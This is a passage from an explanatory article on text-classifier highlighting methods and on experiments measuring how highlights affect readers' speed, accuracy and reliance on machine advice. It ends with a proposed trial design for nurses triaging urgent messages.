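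| LIME | outputs | 5,000 queries by default | document | the score tends to be higher when the word is present |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs | many queries, like LIME | document | the word's average effect as words are added in every order |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | document | the word's share of the change from the baseline's score |
| Attention | attention weights | one pass | document | the network drew on this position, for or against the class |
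| FRESH | the developer trains both classifiers | two passes with attention scores | document | the final classifier saw only this text |
| Learned masks | embeddings and gradients | one pass, after hours of training | document | the classifier can still predict the class from these parts |
| PLEX | embeddings | one pass, after hours of training | document | LIME or SHAP would probably give the word a high weight |
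| Language model | no classifier needed | about 0.4 to 4 cents in these studies | none | the model judged that the passage fits the instruction |

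## What highlights do for the people who read them

A highlighter can closely match the words people mark and still make no difference to a reader's work. Experiments with readers have looked for three effects: faster reading, better decisions, and a greater willingness to accept the machine's answer whether it is right or wrong. An experiment can find any of these without the others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested none of them in 2016. They had people use highlights to choose and repair classifiers, without having to judge the texts themselves.

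### Faster reading

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had 1,337 crowd workers read a series of texts and answer a question about each. Two of the three questions were about abstracts of research papers, and the third was whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights came from other crowd workers, and two researchers rated how useful each one was. Some workers saw no highlights, others saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts, and a final group saw several people's highlights combined. The table gives medians.

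| Question | Seconds, no highlights | Seconds, fastest version with highlights | Accuracy, no highlights | Accuracy, all highlights useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the study involve older adults? | 12.8 | 12.4 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Does it involve technology for online social interaction? | 32.5 | 18.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Is the review about a book? | 15.6 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Useful highlights saved a lot of time on the last two questions. They saved almost none on the first, probably because workers could already scan for words such as "aged 60". But workers answered the technology question fastest when none of the highlights were useful. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlighting and look elsewhere.

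The time savings persisted when the work was more demanding. In a second experiment, 255 workers judged only long abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of them. With six abstracts to a page, the median time was 13.1 seconds with highlights and 23.4 seconds without. However, 41% of the workers offered highlights took on the task, compared with 23% of those who weren't, so the two groups may also have differed in patience.

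Lawyers have even longer documents to read. In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) expect large savings if lawyers only have to read the passages of 50 to 200 words that a classifier picks out.

On short texts, highlights can slow people down. For *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues had 47 tutors and 48 lay people judge whether a tutor's reply to a student counted as effective praise. When they saw only GPT-4's verdict, the tutors took 5.9 seconds per reply and the lay people 6.9. When GPT-4 also highlighted the reply, they took 11.1 and 12.6 seconds, and accuracy didn't change significantly. The replies were so short that highlights could save little reading, and they gave people something else to check.

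### Better decisions

Highlights did not improve the crowd workers' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, even where it rose from 0.67 to 0.78 in the table. But poor highlights did harm on the book question, where workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts were less accurate than every other group.

Misleading highlights hurt workers' performance more than irrelevant ones. On the technology question, workers without highlights reached an F1 of 0.72. F1 was about 0.68 to 0.70 with irrelevant highlights, but fell to between 0.18 and 0.55 on abstracts whose highlights pointed to the wrong answer. Misleading highlights were most harmful when a third of the texts had useful highlights, and less harmful when two thirds did.

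Ramírez and colleagues also tested highlights from three programs, none of them LIME, with 1,035 workers. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question, and showing them didn't improve the workers' accuracy either. One program, a question-answering model, highlighted something even when the abstract contained no relevant passage. A highlighter based on LIME does the same unless the developer first uses the classifier to decide whether to highlight anything.

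A study of hotel reviews appears to show a clear benefit from highlights. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine reviews from ones that paid writers had invented. Each version of the test had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. A linear classifier got 87% right. Some participants saw its prediction, and some saw the ten words with the largest coefficients, shaded according to the size of the coefficient.

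| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights improved people's accuracy by more than ten points when they also saw the classifier's prediction, but only slightly when they didn't. Most of the larger gain came from people following the classifier more often. Participants who saw highlights with the prediction agreed with it 78.7% of the time. If they had chosen at random which predictions to agree with, they would have been right in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 of all cases, or 71%. They were actually right in 72.5%, so they had little success in telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

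### Accepting the machine's answer

When a classifier is far more accurate than its readers, as it was on the hotel reviews, they make better judgments by following it more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which a RoBERTa classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people. Their experiments, which also included logic questions with written explanations, had 1,626 participants in all.

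On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. Seeing the classifier's prediction and its confidence raised this to 89%, which was also better than the classifier alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted class made no significant difference on the beer reviews (88%) or the book reviews.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlights for the predicted class raised people's accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by five points when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the classifier's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to distrust it.

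A more recent experiment found the same trade-off with language models. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had 63 students check worked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw colours linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
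| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, the students worked faster but accepted many more wrong answers. Highlights raised the students' accuracy by 5.7 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the model has to be right even more often for highlights to be worthwhile.

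Asking readers which display they prefer doesn't reveal this problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues showed 166 people two explanations of why a classifier had called a review fake or genuine. One highlighted words and the other gave reasons in sentences. People preferred the sentences on all six scales, including trust and persuasiveness, and some called the highlights arbitrary. The study didn't measure participants' accuracy or check whether the sentences reflected what the classifier had used. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made people follow GPT-4's mistakes more often, while highlights had no significant effect.

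### Why the highlights take the classifier's side

A highlighter usually colours only the words with positive weights for the predicted class. For example, a classifier might give the invented review "Superb food but dreadful service" a 0.55 probability of being positive, and LIME might give "superb" a weight of 0.40 for "positive" and "dreadful" a weight of −0.35. The reader would see only "superb" in colour. If a small change in wording lowered the probability to 0.45, the prediction would change to "negative" and the reader would see only "dreadful", although the evidence had hardly changed.

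Wrong predictions get supporting highlights too, because some words in the text must have raised the score. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, describes a disappointed film review that opens by praising the actor Steve Martin. The classifier labeled it positive, and the highlights included "funniest" and "hilarious". "Disappointment" was among the strongest words pointing to a negative review, but a highlighter that shows only supporting words would not mark it.

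People can often work out a classifier's prediction from such highlights, so hiding the prediction doesn't make the highlights neutral. In Nguyen's experiment, crowd workers saw texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed what the classifier had predicted. On film reviews, they were right 85% of the time with LIME's highlights and 52% with random ones. Even when the classifier was wrong about a review, they correctly guessed its prediction 75% to 85% of the time with LIME's highlights.

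According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, explanations keep people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Highlights for the predicted class help readers find support for the prediction, but readers still have to read the rest of the text to find a reason to reject it.

### Showing evidence for both classes

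The obvious remedy is to highlight evidence for the other class in a second colour. With two classes, that evidence is the words with negative weights, so this takes no extra queries.

Bansal and colleagues compared highlights for both classes with highlights for the predicted class alone. In a pilot with 50 people per version, people who saw highlights for both classes accepted fewer of the classifier's mistakes, but the highlights also helped them less when the classifier was right. In the main study, with about 100 people per version, overall accuracy was similar for the two kinds of highlight, and neither was significantly better than showing the classifier's confidence.

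They also tried a compromise that showed both sides only when the classifier's confidence was below its median. This was sensible because seven of the classifier's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the less confident half. People agreed with the classifier less often on those texts, but overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. People who doubted the classifier didn't necessarily know the right answer, and the remaining mistake in each set came with high confidence and one-sided highlights. Even phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand for each class made no significant difference.

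Highlighting in two colours is still fairer for a reader who has to decide whether the label is right, because it makes them less inclined to agree with the classifier. However, nobody has shown that it improves decisions overall.

### A trial before deployment

Developers use deletion tests to check highlights, but these tests can't replace a trial with readers. On film reviews, Nguyen found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.37 between one such test and how often people correctly guessed the classifier's answer. The telehealth researchers left a trial with doctors to future work, but a small trial isn't expensive.

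Suppose a clinic wants to help nurses decide which messages are urgent. It could compare four versions of the screen:

| Version | What comparing it with the previous version shows |
|---|---|
| Message only | – |
| Message, verdict and confidence | the effect of the advice |
| The same, with highlights for the predicted class | the effect of the highlights |
| The same, with highlights for both classes | the effect of opposing evidence |

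The clinic uses 120 old messages, so that no patient depends on the result. Experienced staff have agreed on the right answer for each one. The set should include 24 messages that the classifier got wrong. These should be real mistakes, shown with the highlights that LIME actually produces, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

**Misleading highlights.** For another 12 messages, the verdict is right but the clinic changes the highlights by hand, highlighting a passage that suggests the wrong answer and leaving the decisive one unhighlighted. Highlighting random words would be a weaker test, since irrelevant highlights did little harm in the crowd experiments. The other 84 messages keep good highlights, because the nurses might learn to ignore all highlights if most were bad.

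Twenty-four nurses each judge all 120 messages, 30 in each version, after a few practice messages. The clinic rotates the versions so that every message appears equally often in each, and spreads the wrong verdicts evenly among them. At 30 seconds a message, this takes each nurse an hour. Each version gets 144 judgments of messages with wrong verdicts. If the judgments are independent, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points, roughly the size of the harm in the experiment with students. Detecting a five-point difference would take about ten times as many judgments.

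The clinic records the median time per message and reports readers' accuracy separately for cases where the classifier's verdict is right, where it is wrong, and where the highlights are misleading. Because the trial contains more classifier mistakes than normal work, the clinic should weight the results by the classifier's real error rate before calculating overall accuracy. It should also count missed urgent messages separately from false alarms.

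*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists common measures of reliance, including how often people agree with the machine and how often they switch to its answer. Agreement alone can overstate reliance, because a nurse may have reached the same answer without help. If nurses make more mistakes on misclassified messages when they see the machine's answer than when they see only the message, the answer is misleading them.

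To follow individual decisions, the clinic can ask for an answer before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the first answer and the advice differ into four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Keeps first answer | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | incorrect self-reliance | correct reliance on the AI |

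Measuring how much reading time the highlights save requires a separate session with messages the nurses haven't read before.

To check whether readers miss details, the clinic can ask after some messages about a fact that the program didn't highlight, such as when the pain began. Bansal and colleagues point out that a reader might stop at a highlighted first sentence and miss an ending that contradicts it. A question about the ending would show whether readers saved time by skipping text that mattered.
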